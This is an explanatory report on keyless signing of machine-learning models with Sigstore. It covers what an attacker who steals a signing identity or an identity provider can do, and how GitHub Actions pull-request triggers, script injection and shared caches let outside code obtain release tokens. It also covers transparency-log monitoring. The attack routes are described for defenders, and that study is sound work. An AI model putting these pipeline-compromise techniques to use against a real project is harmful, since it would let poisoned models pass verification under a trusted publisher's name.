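# Identity-provider and CI pipeline compromise in keyless model signing

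## How a model is signed without a long-lived key

A digital signature lets the person who receives a file check who signed it and whether anything in it has changed since. Traditionally the signer keeps a private key for years, signs with it, and publishes a matching public key with which anyone can check the result. The weak point is the private key, because whoever steals it can sign as its owner. Keyless signing removes that standing secret. The signer generates a new key for each signature, logs in to an account with a service such as Google or GitHub, receives a certificate that ties the key to the account and expires within minutes, signs, and throws the key away. (The name is slightly off. There is a key, but nobody has to keep it.)

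Most keyless signing runs through Sigstore, an open-source project that operates the necessary services for free. Programmers first used it to sign software packages. In April 2025, Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of model-signing, a tool that signs machine-learning models in the same way. They built it within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, which published the tool's file format in June 2025 as a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

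### What a signature on a model shows

A trained model is distributed as a folder. Most of its size comes from the weights, the numbers that training produced, which often fill several files of many gigabytes each. The folder also holds smaller files for the configuration and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model reads. One company may train the model, a second may fine-tune it, and a third may build it into a product. They usually pass it along through a model hub such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, and someone could alter the files at each handover. Google points out that the recipient is unlikely to notice a change by inspecting the files, because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, and an attacker can plant behaviour that appears only on particular inputs.

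According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), a signature lets a recipient verify that the expected source published the model and that nobody has tampered with it afterwards. But the signature will still be valid if someone poisoned the training data or swapped the weights before the publisher signed them. Google likewise says its case for signing holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

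The format treats the folder as a unit. The tool lists every file with its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and then signs the list, known as the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if each file were signed separately, someone could assemble a model from properly signed files that were never meant to go together. Signing the manifest prevents this because one signature covers the whole set. In Red Hat's demonstration, a signed copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model passed verification, but after its configuration file was deleted, the tool reported a signature mismatch.

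### Signing, step by step

The publisher runs `model_signing sign` with the name of the folder. Keyless signing is the default, so the command needs no other options. The tool and Sigstore's services then take these steps.

1. The tool hashes the files and writes each file's path and hash into the manifest. It can hash very large files in pieces, and it skips the housekeeping files of Git, the version-control system that hubs use.

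2. It generates a key pair in memory: a private key to sign with and a public key for checking.

3. The publisher logs in. A browser page opens with a choice of identity providers, the services that vouch for who is signing; on the public service these are Google, GitHub and Microsoft. After the login the tool holds an identity token, a short-lived statement in the OpenID Connect (OIDC) format, signed by the service that issued it, about who has just logged in. For a person the important content is an email address. This is so even for a GitHub login, as Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* notes: the certificate will carry the user's email and not the GitHub username.

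4. The tool sends the identity token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, meaning the service that issues the certificates. With them goes a small proof that the sender really has the private key. The proof is a signature, made with that key, over the field of the token that names its subject.

5. Fulcio checks the token. According to Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview*, it reads from the token which provider issued it, downloads that provider's public signing keys and confirms that the provider's signature is genuine. It accepts tokens only from providers on a configured list. It then checks the proof from step 4 and makes out a certificate containing the public key, the identity from the token and the address of the provider. Before handing the certificate over, Fulcio enters it in a public log of all the certificates it has issued.

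6. The tool signs the manifest with the private key. It has to be quick about it, since the certificate is valid for ten minutes, as Sigstore's *Fulcio* states.

7. The tool records the signature in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, a public record to which entries can be added but from which none can be removed. The entry holds a hash of what the publisher signed, the signature and the public key, and it carries a timestamp. Rekor is separate from Fulcio's log of certificates: one lists who received a certificate, the other what they signed.

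8. The tool discards the private key. It packs the manifest, the signature, the certificate and the details of the log entry into a single file, by default `model.sig`, which the publisher uploads next to the weights.

The timestamp in step 7 lets a verifier accept the signature after the certificate has expired. This is necessary because the certificate lasts only ten minutes, while people will download the model for years. A verifier would normally reject an expired certificate, but the log entry shows that the signature already existed while the certificate was valid. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software-security company Chainguard, explains the underlying assumption that once the certificate has expired and the key is gone, nobody can make another valid signature under that certificate. In November 2026 Chainguard found a flaw that broke this assumption, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed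 it on the day they received the report.

Publishers can also search Rekor for their own names to find signatures they did not make, because every signature made in the normal way leaves a public entry. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the manual for the current generation of the tool, instructs signers to do this. The log does not block anything by itself, so publishers must check it to find these signatures.

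### Verification and the two expected values

After downloading the folder and `model.sig`, the user runs `model_signing verify` and must supply both the identity that should have signed the model and the identity provider that should have vouched for that identity.

The tool checks that the certificate came from Fulcio, using a copy of Fulcio's root certificate that Sigstore distributes through a separate protected channel. It compares the identity and provider in the certificate with the two values the user supplied. It checks the manifest's signature against the public key in the certificate, and the evidence that Rekor recorded the signature. Then it hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. Verification fails if any of these checks fails.

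Security depends mostly on the comparison with the two expected values, because anyone with an email account can get a certificate from Fulcio. Suppose a stranger downloads a model, alters the weights, signs the altered folder with a personal Gmail login and uploads it to a hub under a familiar name. The hashes match, the signature is mathematically valid, and Rekor has a proper entry for it, but the certificate carries the stranger's address. A user who had not specified which address to expect would have no grounds for rejecting the model. The tool therefore requires the user to specify one and, in the words of its manual, offers "no sensible defaults" for verification.

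The signer's identity has to include the provider trusted to vouch for the email address, as well as the address itself, because a second login service could issue a token containing the same address.

The tool does not tell the user which values are right. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that works on security standards for AI, has users decide whether they trust an identity before they validate the signature. In practice, users will mostly copy the two values from the publisher's documentation, so someone able to edit that page could point them to a different identity.

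Large installations decide once which identity and provider to trust, then have software check the signatures. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an add-on for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications on clusters of machines. An administrator writes the expected identity and provider into a settings file. Before an application that uses the model starts, the add-on verifies the model's signature and blocks the application if verification fails. Sigstore described the add-on at its release as an early proof of concept. This arrangement is sensible, but no person checks the model or signature again after setup, so the add-on accepts anything signed under the expected identity.

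### IBM's Granite models, and the same command for a workflow

IBM's Granite family of open models is the clearest public example of keyless signing by a large model publisher. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that changes may break existing setups. It instructs users to download the complete weight files, make sure the local copy is unmodified, install model-signing 1.1.1 and run the verify command. The expected identity is the email address Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and the expected provider is IBM's own login server rather than Google, GitHub or Microsoft.

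An organisation can run private copies of Fulcio and Rekor, but users who verify against them have to add an option specifying their location. IBM's command has no such option, so the certificates presumably come from the public Fulcio, with IBM's login server on its list of providers. If so, a public certificate authority issues certificates in Granite's name to anyone IBM's server identifies as Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

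A signer can be a person at a browser, but many projects leave releases to a continuous integration (CI) pipeline, a set of automated jobs that test, build and publish the project. Most of what follows involves GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI system. A project keeps its files and their history in a *repository*. A *workflow* is a file of instructions in the repository that GitHub carries out when an event occurs, such as a new release. It consists of one or more *jobs*, each of which runs on a *runner*, typically a temporary virtual machine that GitHub provides. A step in a job often calls an *action*, a reusable piece of automation that the workflow refers to by name and version and that a third party may have written. An outsider who wants to contribute makes a personal copy of the repository, called a *fork*, edits it, and offers the change back as a *pull request*. Projects commonly run workflows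 on pull requests to test them, so outsiders' code routinely ends up on runners.

When a workflow signs a model, nobody logs in. GitHub itself gives the job an identity token, and the token describes the workflow where a person's token would give an email address. Such an identity, belonging to an automated job, is a workload identity. The signing steps are otherwise the same, and so is the verify command, apart from the two values:

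| Value that the user supplies | Granite 4.2 and earlier | A model signed in GitHub Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected identity | `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` | The workflow's address on GitHub, ending for example in `octo-org/octo-automation/.github/workflows/oidc.yml@refs/heads/main` |
| Expected identity provider | IBM's own login server | GitHub's token service for Actions |

The long address, an example from the manual, contains an account (octo-org), a repository (octo-automation), a workflow file (oidc.yml) and a branch (main). It doesn't name a person. A user who accepts this identity accepts anything that workflow file signs when it runs on that branch, regardless of who started the run or what code it pulled in. The tool also supports workload identities from GitLab, Google Cloud and the CI service Buildkite.

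### Who signs keylessly today

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the tool, recommends keyless signing for every machine-learning pipeline, with the model signed automatically at the end of training. The big publishers that sign their models mostly use other methods.

IBM has moved away from keyless signing for its newer Granite models. According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, the keyless instructions apply to Granite 4.2 and earlier. From Granite 5.0 onward, users verify against a certificate that traces back to DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority, and compare the certificate fingerprints with a published list. The page gives no reason for the change. The new method also covers PatchTST-FM-r2, a forecasting model that IBM Research's *IBM releases SOTA Granite Time Series PatchTST-FM-r2 model with commercial-friendly license* (2026)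 announced in September. A commercial certificate of this kind implies that IBM holds a long-lived private key and has to guard it.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It has used the OMS format with a private signing key from the start, and NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes how users download the company's public certificate to check the signatures. Red Hat distributes Granite models with its own products, and customers verify them with Red Hat's product signing keys. Some large publishers have therefore adopted the OMS format, but its keyless option has few users.

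Model hubs could quickly reverse that by signing each model during upload. OpenSSF describes a system that does this, still a prototype, which Google built with Kaggle. Authors upload as usual, and the hub acts as identity provider, obtains a short-lived certificate in the name of the uploader's hub account, and stores the signature with the model. If hubs adopted this, an ordinary hub login would become a signing identity for every author on the site.

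Keyless signing is much further along for software packages than for models. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, surveyed the public registries that distribute packages and found Sigstore signatures in use at npm (for JavaScript), PyPI (for Python) and RubyGems (for Ruby). npm has offered signed statements of a package's origin since April 2023. Since July 2025 it has produced them by default for projects that publish from a supported CI pipeline with short-lived credentials instead of a stored password. This difference in uptake explains why the recorded attacks on keyless signing almost all involve packages. Applying their lessons to model weights is an inference. It has a solid technical basis, because model-signing is built on Sigstore's Python library and by default uses the same Fulcio and Rekor services. It is less certain where signing habits differ,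 because a team that signs one large model by hand every few months is not exposed in the same way as a package that releases from a workflow every week.

In step 5, Fulcio depends entirely on the identity provider to establish who is signing, and that dependence carries over without any inference. Fulcio can establish that a token came from IBM's login server or from GitHub, but not that the person who typed the password was the employee entitled to use Granite.Preview@ibm.com, or that the workflow ran only code the project had approved. Sigstore's *Security model* lists this among the things Sigstore does not guarantee: if someone compromises an identity or an identity provider, Fulcio may issue certificates that it should not.

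## What the design analysis says a stolen identity allows

In Sigstore's *Threat Model*, the project's maintainers describe what an attacker could do after taking control of one or more of eight system components. They call the worst outcome an arbitrary software attack, in which the attacker can sign any file and the usual checks will accept it. A related peer-reviewed paper with a formal attacker model appeared at a computer-security conference in 2022, according to Sigstore's announcement at the time.

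### One account, a whole provider, or Fulcio

Some of the scenarios are fairly harmless. An attacker who takes over a program that monitors the logs can raise false alarms and do little else, because Sigstore's administrators check the reports by hand. An attacker who takes over Fulcio's certificate log can make genuine certificates appear to be missing, which blocks good signatures but forges none. These cases matter more for a signed model:

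| The attacker controls | What the attacker can do | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One account | Sign anything that account may sign | Perhaps through the identity provider's own recovery process |
| The identity provider | Sign anything in the provider's domain | Sigstore lists none |
| Fulcio | Sign as anyone, from any provider | Sigstore withdraws trust in the compromised Fulcio |
| Rekor | Change timestamps, so that a signature made outside the certificate's ten minutes looks valid | Sigstore replaces Rekor's keys |
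| Sigstore's root of trust, the keys from which users learn which Fulcio and Rekor to accept | Pose as Fulcio, Rekor and the rest | None until Sigstore regains control of the root |

Users of Granite 4.2 expect a certificate that names the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's login server. An attacker who can log in under that address can sign any folder as Granite, but cannot sign as anyone else. An attacker who controls the login server can have it issue a token for that address, or any other address it vouches for, without stealing a password. Users who expect Google as the provider would still reject the resulting certificate because it names IBM's server. For the same reason, a break-in at Google would not affect Granite. An attacker who controls Fulcio is not limited to one provider and can issue a certificate that matches whatever two values the user supplies.

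If a small company runs its own login server, compromising the whole provider may give an attacker little more than compromising one account. Compromising Google, GitHub or Microsoft would give an attacker far more, because those three authenticate everyone who signs through the public service's ordinary login page.

The repairs also differ. If an attacker takes over Fulcio, Sigstore can revoke trust in it for everybody at once. It can't do that for a stolen account, because no part of Sigstore has malfunctioned. The provider accepted the login, Fulcio received a genuine token, and Rekor recorded a genuine signature. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (Schorlemmer, Burmane and colleagues, 2024) points out that the services run independently, so users can catch tampering in one by comparing it with the others. For instance, an altered signature record would no longer match the certificate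 log. This comparison can't reveal a stolen login, because all the records agree. Sigstore's maintainers write that Sigstore does not handle account compromise, and they ask identity providers to offer a way to revoke stolen accounts.

A valid signature is therefore only "a proof of access to that identity", as PyPI's *Security model and considerations* puts it for Python packages signed in the same way.

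### Why ten minutes is long enough

A ten-minute certificate limits only when someone can make a signature, so the damage from an attack can last longer than ten minutes. Suppose a publisher signs its models as models@example.com, with Google as the identity provider, and one Monday an employee types the account's password into a fake login page.

- 09:00. The attacker logs in as models@example.com, with the altered weights ready to sign.
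- 09:01. Fulcio issues a certificate that is valid until 09:11.
- 09:02. The attacker signs the manifest. Rekor records the signature with the time 09:02, and the tool discards the private key.
- 09:11. The certificate expires.
- 09:40. The publisher notices a login from an unfamiliar place, changes the password and closes every open session. The attacker can no longer sign anything.
- 14:00. A user downloads the altered model and verifies it. The address and the provider match, and the log shows that the signature existed at 09:02, while the certificate was valid. Verification succeeds.
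- The same Monday a year later. Another user verifies the same copy, and it succeeds again.

The certificate's expiry at 09:11 made no difference to the attacker, who had finished nine minutes earlier. The attacker could also have continued beyond the ten-minute lifetime, because each new login between 09:00 and 09:40 would have produced a new certificate. Each certificate can sign any number of models before it expires. The short lifetime does protect against someone who finds the throwaway key later, since a signature made with it at noon would carry a timestamp outside the valid period.

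The publisher has no good way to withdraw the 09:02 signature. Fulcio's designers chose short-lived certificates to avoid having to revoke them. Sigstore suggests that a small organisation keep a blocklist of bad files, which works for users who check it. The two values that a user supplies for verification contain no dates, so the user cannot use them to reject only the signatures made that morning. If the publisher gives up the address, users who stop accepting it will also reject the genuine models until the publisher signs them again under another identity.

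The attacker still has to get the model to its victims. Access to the mailbox may not give access to the publisher's Hugging Face page, and Sigstore's threat model does not cover file storage. But the verify command checks a folder's contents, not where it came from, so a copy on another page or on a company's internal mirror also passes.

### Compared with a stolen key

The designers justify accepting this risk first by pointing to how badly people look after keys. According to Sigstore, signing with long-lived certificates assumes that users will not lose the private key and that no thief will hold it for long. Schorlemmer and colleagues note that someone must also store the key safely, hand it on when staff leave, and get the public key to every user. Trail of Bits, a security company that helps to develop Sigstore, argued in *We sign code now* (2022) that keeping a key only in memory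 and never reusing it greatly reduces both the threat of theft and the harm from it. PyPI calls the arrangement a trade-off between usability and trust, because users now depend on Fulcio to tie keys to identities, much as web browsers depend on certificate authorities to tie keys to websites.

By comparison, a project that signs from its CI pipeline with a long-lived key usually stores the key as a secret, a value that the CI service keeps and gives to the jobs that need it. An attacker who runs code in one of those jobs, even for a minute, can copy the key and then sign on any computer, at any time, until users stop trusting the public key. Signing with a copied key requires no contact with the publisher or any outside service, so the publisher may not learn of the theft, and users may go on trusting the key for years. If the publisher does find out, every signature made with the key becomes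 doubtful, as Schorlemmer and colleagues note, and the publisher has to distribute a new key. Without an independent record of when each signature was made, users can't tell the publisher's earlier signatures from the attacker's.

A stolen login gives the thief access to the publisher's account but no lasting signing key, and the access ends when the publisher or the provider revokes it. Each signature requires a login at the provider, a certificate from Fulcio and an entry in Rekor, so the thief leaves records in at least three places, two of them public. The timestamps also help identify models signed before the theft. If the login was stolen in June, a genuine model signed in March has a log entry from before that date.

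A stolen login is about as useful as a copied key for signing one malicious model, because either gives the thief a signature that verifies. Keyless signing helps afterward, because a thief with a stolen login can't keep signing in secret, as one with a copied key can. I think the comparison makes keyless signing look slightly better than it is if it covers only CI secrets.

A publisher can also keep a long-lived key in a hardware module or a cloud key service that never releases it. A thief who gains access can then sign with the key but can't copy it, so the theft yields only access, as it does in keyless signing. Signatures made with long-lived keys can also go in the public log. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the company's AICR software tool records its signatures in Rekor by default, even when it signs with a key from a cloud key service.

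Keyless signing also gives attackers another way in. Phishing an employee's email password would not normally yield a signing key, but with keyless signing that password can be all an attacker needs to sign as the employee. Schorlemmer and colleagues quote a senior manager who liked signing with a GitHub identity but added a condition: "unless my GitHub identity has been compromised, that's much better."

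### The accounts people sign with

That condition is hard for anyone outside the publisher to check. An address such as Granite.Preview@ibm.com names a product rather than a person. If several employees can log in under an address like that, an attacker needs to fool only one of them, and a former employee may still know the password. The certificate shows the same address whoever logs in, so the publisher can't use the public log to work out whose login the attacker used. Only the provider's own records might show that.

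Sigstore recommends two-factor login for every account used for signing, preferably with a hardware key or an authenticator app rather than codes sent by text message or phone call. But it says it can't check through OIDC whether an account has two-factor login turned on, so signers have to enforce the rule themselves. The signature and its certificate don't show how the signer logged in, so someone deciding whether to run a model can't require two-factor login.

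Account recovery can let an attacker take over even a careful owner's identity. Providers need a way to let people back in after they lose a password or phone, and an attacker who gets through that process obtains the same identity as the owner. Sigstore suggests that users' policies consider how a provider handles compromise and recovery, and whether it verifies who its customers are. Few people who download a model could say how Google does these things, let alone how a company's private login server does.

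*DiVerify* (2024), a research proposal, addresses the same weakness. It argues that identity-based signatures contain no verifiable information about the circumstances in which they were made, and that the schemes assume the identity provider and signing software are sound. It proposes checking identity through several sources, so that deceiving one provider would no longer be enough for an attacker.

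### The public log as an answer

Sigstore argues that a thief cannot misuse an identity in secret. Users' software rejects a certificate that is missing from Fulcio's log, so an attacker who wants a signature to verify has to leave evidence where the publisher can find it. But an insider who can log in still gets a valid signature, which the log records but does not prevent. Sigstore therefore claimed too much when it launched version 1.0 of model-signing and presented the log as a way to stop dishonest employees from releasing models in their company's name.

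After a theft, Rekor entries still help the publisher narrow down when the attacker had access. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (Trail of Bits, 2025) notes that attackers can hide or obscure the other traces of a bad release, such as tags and CI logs, but cannot remove an entry from Rekor. Investigators used the log after the December 2024 compromise of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision.

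All of this depends on publishers checking, since Fulcio does not monitor its own log for suspicious certificates. In 2025 Sigstore's maintainers asked OpenSSF for $96,000 for 320 hours of work on a monitoring tool. *Sigstore Transparency Log Monitoring*, their request, states, "A signature present in an unaudited log adds little value". The existing tool, rekor-monitor, was not then ready for production, and its maintainers had no time to develop it. Trail of Bits did the work and announced the results in December 2025.

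A publisher runs rekor-monitor as a scheduled workflow on GitHub, ideally every hour. As Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* explains, the tool reads log entries, compares the identities in their certificates with a list the publisher wrote, and reports matches by email or by opening an issue on GitHub. It can't distinguish the publisher's signatures from those made with a stolen identity, so a person has to compare each match with the publisher's record of releases. This should be easy for a team that signs a model every few months, since any alert in between is suspicious. The monitor should run under an account that the signing identity can't control, or the thief could switch it off.

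Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, put a number on the delay. They built a signing system for containers, which are packaged applications, out of Fulcio, Rekor and rekor-monitor. Their software admits a container only if the signature is valid, the signer is on an approved list, the log contains the signature, and the logged time falls within the certificate's lifetime. An attacker with an approved identity passes all four checks. If the monitor runs at intervals of *T*<sub>mon</sub>, the delay *D* before it detects the misuse satisfies

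0 ≤ *D* ≤ *T*<sub>mon</sub>.

If the monitor runs every hour on the hour, it would report the 09:02 signature from the example at 10:00 at the earliest. Fotiou and colleagues found that entries typically took about 12 minutes to appear in Rekor, and the formula leaves out the time before a person reads the alert and acts on it.

The design analysis proposes that a site accept a signature only after its entry has been in the log for a set period, *T*<sub>acc</sub>. This helps only if the period is longer than the monitoring interval, the log delay and the publisher's reaction time combined, and if the publisher has a way to tell the site to refuse the file. The wait also holds up urgent security fixes. Model weights are rarely that urgent, so a delay of a day or two seems to matter less for them than for most software.

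### Whether the monitor notices a signed model

Sigstore's threat model describes two limits on rekor-monitor. It matches identities only as exact strings, and it reads only one type of log entry, hashedrekord. Exact matching suits an email address better than a workflow, whose address ends in a branch or version tag that may change with each release. The exact-match limit no longer applies, since the instructions in Sigstore's *rekor-monitor* (2024) already had publishers write identities as regular expressions, patterns that can cover every version of a workflow's address. The instructions also warn that the monitor starts from the newest part of the log, so a publisher who sets it up after a theft has to search the older entries separately.

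A monitor that read only Rekor's hashedrekord entries would miss a model signed in the default way, including one signed with a stolen identity. A hashedrekord entry normally records the hash of a single file and a signature over it. According to Red Hat, the model-signing tool instead wraps the manifest and the signature together in a DSSE envelope, a standard container for signed statements. Rekor has had a separate entry type for these envelopes, called dsse.

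That restriction was still in the monitor's instructions in December 2024, and Sigstore's *Rekor* still describes identity monitoring as a work in progress that covers a limited set of entry types. But Trail of Bits presents the finished tool as a way for maintainers on PyPI and npm to watch for unexpected attestations, and Rekor has an entry type for attestations, dsse. The monitor therefore probably supports more entry types than its documentation says. A publisher can check by signing a test folder and seeing whether the monitor sends an alert.

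Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* introduced a redesigned log that is cheaper to run and easier to read in bulk. Sigstore later changed the new log to record DSSE envelopes as hashedrekord entries, which removes the mismatch when the signing software is up to date. But Sigstore has dropped its plan to make the new log the default, and the public service will keep using the old one for the foreseeable future.

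NVIDIA found that the old log is difficult to monitor for some identities. AICR's releases are signed by a workflow, and the old log's search function can't look up a workflow's address, so NVIDIA would have had to read every entry in the log. It measured such a scan as roughly 50 times slower than the log's growth. The new log is about a hundred times faster to scan, which is enough to keep up, so NVIDIA moved its signatures there.

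Even after the move to the new log, NVIDIA's verification command accepts entries from either log, so someone who had stolen the release identity could record a signature in the old log while the company watched the new one. Fulcio's certificate log would reveal the theft whichever log the thief used, because every certificate goes there first. Rekor-monitor can now scan that certificate log. When Sigstore's maintainers applied for their funding in 2025, they knew of no monitor that watched it and matched its entries against Rekor.

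Monitors could also raise false alarms, because Rekor accepts certificates from any issuer, including ones that people make themselves. *Alert only for certificates issued from a set of trusted roots* (haydentherapper, 2024) warned that a prankster could log such a certificate with someone else's address and set off that person's monitor. Users' software would reject the signature, but a publisher who receives enough of these alerts may stop reading them. Trail of Bits' version of the monitor can check that a certificate comes from a trusted authority such as Fulcio before raising an alert.

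Each publisher still has to set up and run a monitor. Trail of Bits names as a possible next step a hosted service that would send alerts to publishers who enter an address in a web form. Blauzvern and Martin-Jones (2025), in *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset*, released a searchable copy of Rekor for researchers studying how people sign software. They tell publishers to keep monitoring the log directly.

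## How a GitHub Actions job proves its identity

Unlike the people in the attacks described so far, a workflow has no login to steal. An attacker who wants to sign as the publisher has to either get code into a job that can obtain an identity token from GitHub or alter the files before that job signs them.

### Requesting the token

A job can obtain a token only if the workflow file grants it the `id-token: write` permission. Despite its name, the permission lets the job fetch a token but gives it no write access to anything else, as GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* explains. The publisher can grant it to one job, or at the top of the file to every job in the workflow.

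1. GitHub places two values in the runner's environment, where programs in the job can read them: the address of its token service and a temporary credential for using it.
2. A program in the job sends the credential to that address and names an audience, meaning the service that will receive the token. Fulcio accepts only tokens whose audience is `sigstore`.
3. GitHub writes a token describing the run, signs it and returns it.

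The statements in a token are called claims. GitHub fills them in, and the program requesting the token can choose only the audience, so one workflow can't pose as another. PyPI notes, for example, that a workflow file called `foo.yml` can't obtain a token that names `bar.yml` in the same repository. A stranger also can't obtain the project's token by opening an ordinary pull request from a fork, even if the pull request triggers a workflow that requests one.

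### What the token contains

Suppose a company, Example Lab, publishes a model named Heron from the repository `example-lab/heron`. A maintainer manually starts the workflow `release.yml` on the main branch. The job uses a GitHub *environment* named `release`, a group of settings that can, for example, require a colleague to approve the job before it runs. The table shows the main claims in the job's token. The third column follows Sigstore's list of certificate fields, published with Fulcio 1.7.1.

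| Claim | Sample value | In the certificate | Compared by `model_signing verify` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss`, the issuer | `https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com` | Yes | Yes |
| `aud`, the audience | `sigstore` | No | No |
| `sub`, the subject | `repo:example-lab@123456/heron@456789:environment:release` | No | No |
| `repository` | `example-lab/heron` | Yes | Indirectly |
| `repository_owner_id` | `123456` | Yes | No |
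| `ref`, the branch or tag | `refs/heads/main` | Yes | Indirectly |
| `sha`, the commit (a saved state of the repository) | `4be19c…` | Yes | No |
| `workflow_ref`, the workflow that started the run | `example-lab/heron/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main` | Yes | Indirectly |
| `job_workflow_ref`, the workflow file containing the job | The same | Yes, as the signing identity | Yes |
| `event_name`, the trigger | `workflow_dispatch` (a manual start) | Yes | No |
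| `environment` | `release` | No | No |
| `actor`, the account that started the run | `heron-maintainer` | No | No |
| `runner_environment` | `github-hosted` | Yes | No |
| `run_id` | `8841200317` | Yes, in the run's web address | No |

The fields marked "Indirectly" are part of the signing identity, so checking the identity also checks them. Anyone who opens the certificate can read the other fields, but `model_signing verify` doesn't compare them with expected values.

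GitHub has its own command for checking provenance attestations, which are signed statements of which repository and workflow produced a file. It is less strict by default. The user has to name only a repository or an account, and checks on the workflow file, branch, commit and type of runner are optional, according to GitHub's *gh attestation verify*. A user who supplies only the account name `example-lab` would accept an attestation from a neglected test workflow in any of the company's repositories.

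If Example Lab requires a second person to approve every release, a certificate with the fields of version 1.7.1 contains no evidence that the job was subject to that rule, because it has no `environment` field. A package registry that receives the token itself can check the environment.

The identity can be misleading when a company keeps its signing steps in a *reusable workflow*, a shared file that workflows in other repositories call, because Fulcio takes the identity from the shared file. In Sigstore's sample token, the identity contains the repository name `octo-automation`, while the code being built is in `octo-repo`. A user who checks only the identity can tell which shared file did the signing, but not which repository called it. GitHub permits calls from outside the organisation if the caller grants the token permission, so a stranger could call a public shared file and obtain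 a certificate with the same identity. The repository field would show the stranger's repository, but `model_signing verify` doesn't compare that field.

Account names cause a similar problem, because when an owner renames or deletes a GitHub account, somebody else may be able to register the old name and recreate the repository. PyPI calls this an account resurrection attack and prevents it by checking the owner's permanent ID number. GitHub includes such numbers in the subject claim for repositories created after 15 July 2026. But Fulcio builds the signing identity from `job_workflow_ref`, which contains only names. The owner's number is in a separate certificate field, which the model-signing command doesn't check. If a lab renames its account, whoever registers the old name may therefore be able to sign models with the lab's old identity.

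### The permission belongs to the whole job

No claim in the token identifies the program that requested it. The steps of a job run on the same machine, and GitHub grants permission to request a token to the job as a whole. A job that releases a model might fetch the repository, install Python libraries, convert the weights to another format, run a short evaluation and then sign. Only the signing step needs a token, but a library installed for the evaluation, a conversion script or a program restored from a cache can also request one. Each receives the same claims because the claims describe the run, so Fulcio cannot tell the programs apart.

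The attacker doesn't have to sign on the runner. Malicious code could send the token to another computer, which generates a key pair and obtains a certificate from Fulcio before the token expires. The attacker can then sign weights that were never on the runner. The certificate would still contain the URL of a genuine run, and the log of that run might look normal.

Documentation doesn't always make this risk clear. The sample job in npm's *Trusted publishers*, last edited in September 2025, has permission to request tokens while it installs a project's dependencies, builds it, tests it and publishes it. Any dependency that runs code during installation or testing could request a token itself, without having to intercept one. The same page describes the tokens as something that "cannot be extracted or reused". PyPI's documentation more accurately explains that anyone who intercepts a token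 can use it until it expires.

PyPI therefore advises projects to build in one job and publish in another, so that as few steps as possible can reach the token. This separation protects the token, but the files may still be vulnerable. GitHub's *Secure use reference* warns that one job can compromise another, for instance by writing files that a later job processes. A malicious library in Heron's conversion job could change the weights before the signing job signs them, giving the attacker a valid signature without access to a token.

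### Pull requests and injected text

GitHub's ordinary `pull_request` trigger lets projects test outsiders' code fairly safely. GitHub's *Uso seguro de pull_request_target* explains that GitHub runs the workflow file with the pull request's changes applied. An outsider could have written anything in that file, so for a pull request from a fork, GitHub withholds the project's secrets. It also gives the job only read access through `GITHUB_TOKEN`, a separate credential that each job receives for working with the repository.

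GitHub offers another trigger, `pull_request_target`, for tasks that need more access, such as labelling incoming pull requests or running tests that download from a private registry. An outsider's pull request still starts the workflow, but GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's default branch and runs it with access to the project's secrets. PyPI lists this trigger as the exception to the rule that outsiders' pull requests can't obtain identity tokens. The workflow file must still grant permission to request a token.

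This arrangement is safe as long as the workflow runs only the project's code, but it becomes dangerous if the workflow's author has it fetch and test the outsider's version. Fetching the files is harmless by itself, but the next step may run a build script, test command or configuration file from the pull request, and an attacker can put commands in any of them. Security researchers call this a *pwn request*. Other triggers that give a job secrets, such as a comment on an issue, create the same danger if the job downloads and runs outside code. In 2026 GitHub changed its standard action for fetching code to block the most common forms of this attack by default.

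Sometimes an attacker can run commands in a workflow by supplying only a line of text. GitHub's *Script injections* describes a workflow that checks whether a pull request's title begins with a certain word. GitHub pastes the title into the script before the script runs. If the title contains a quotation mark, the shell (the program that runs the script) may read the mark as the end of the title and the rest as a command. Branch names and email addresses can carry commands in the same way, and the attackers in the Ultralytics compromise used branch names.

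With either method, the attacker's code runs in whichever workflow was vulnerable. If that is `test.yml`, any identity token the code obtains names `test.yml`, and a user who expects `release.yml` will reject the signature. Many test workflows don't have permission to request an identity token. The attacker therefore has to get from the test workflow into the release workflow. A `GITHUB_TOKEN` with write access may be enough, because the attacker can use it to change the project's files. Until recently, an attacker without write access could also get in through a shared cache.

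### A cache shared with the release job

GitHub's own runners start each job on a clean machine, so every job would normally have to download its libraries again. To save time, a job can cache them for later jobs. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, the branch or tag of a run determines which caches it shares, regardless of which workflow or job is running. A test workflow started by `pull_request_target` and a release workflow run from the main branch could therefore use the same cache.

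Suppose an attacker's code runs in Heron's test workflow and saves an altered library in the cache under the label that the release job will look up. This changes nothing in the repository, so a maintainer reviewing recent commits would not find it. When the maintainer starts a release a few days later, the release job restores the altered library and runs it. The attacker's code can now request a token that names `release.yml`, the main branch, the approved environment and the maintainer who started the run. Every claim is true, so even a user who checked every field of the certificate would have no reason to reject it.

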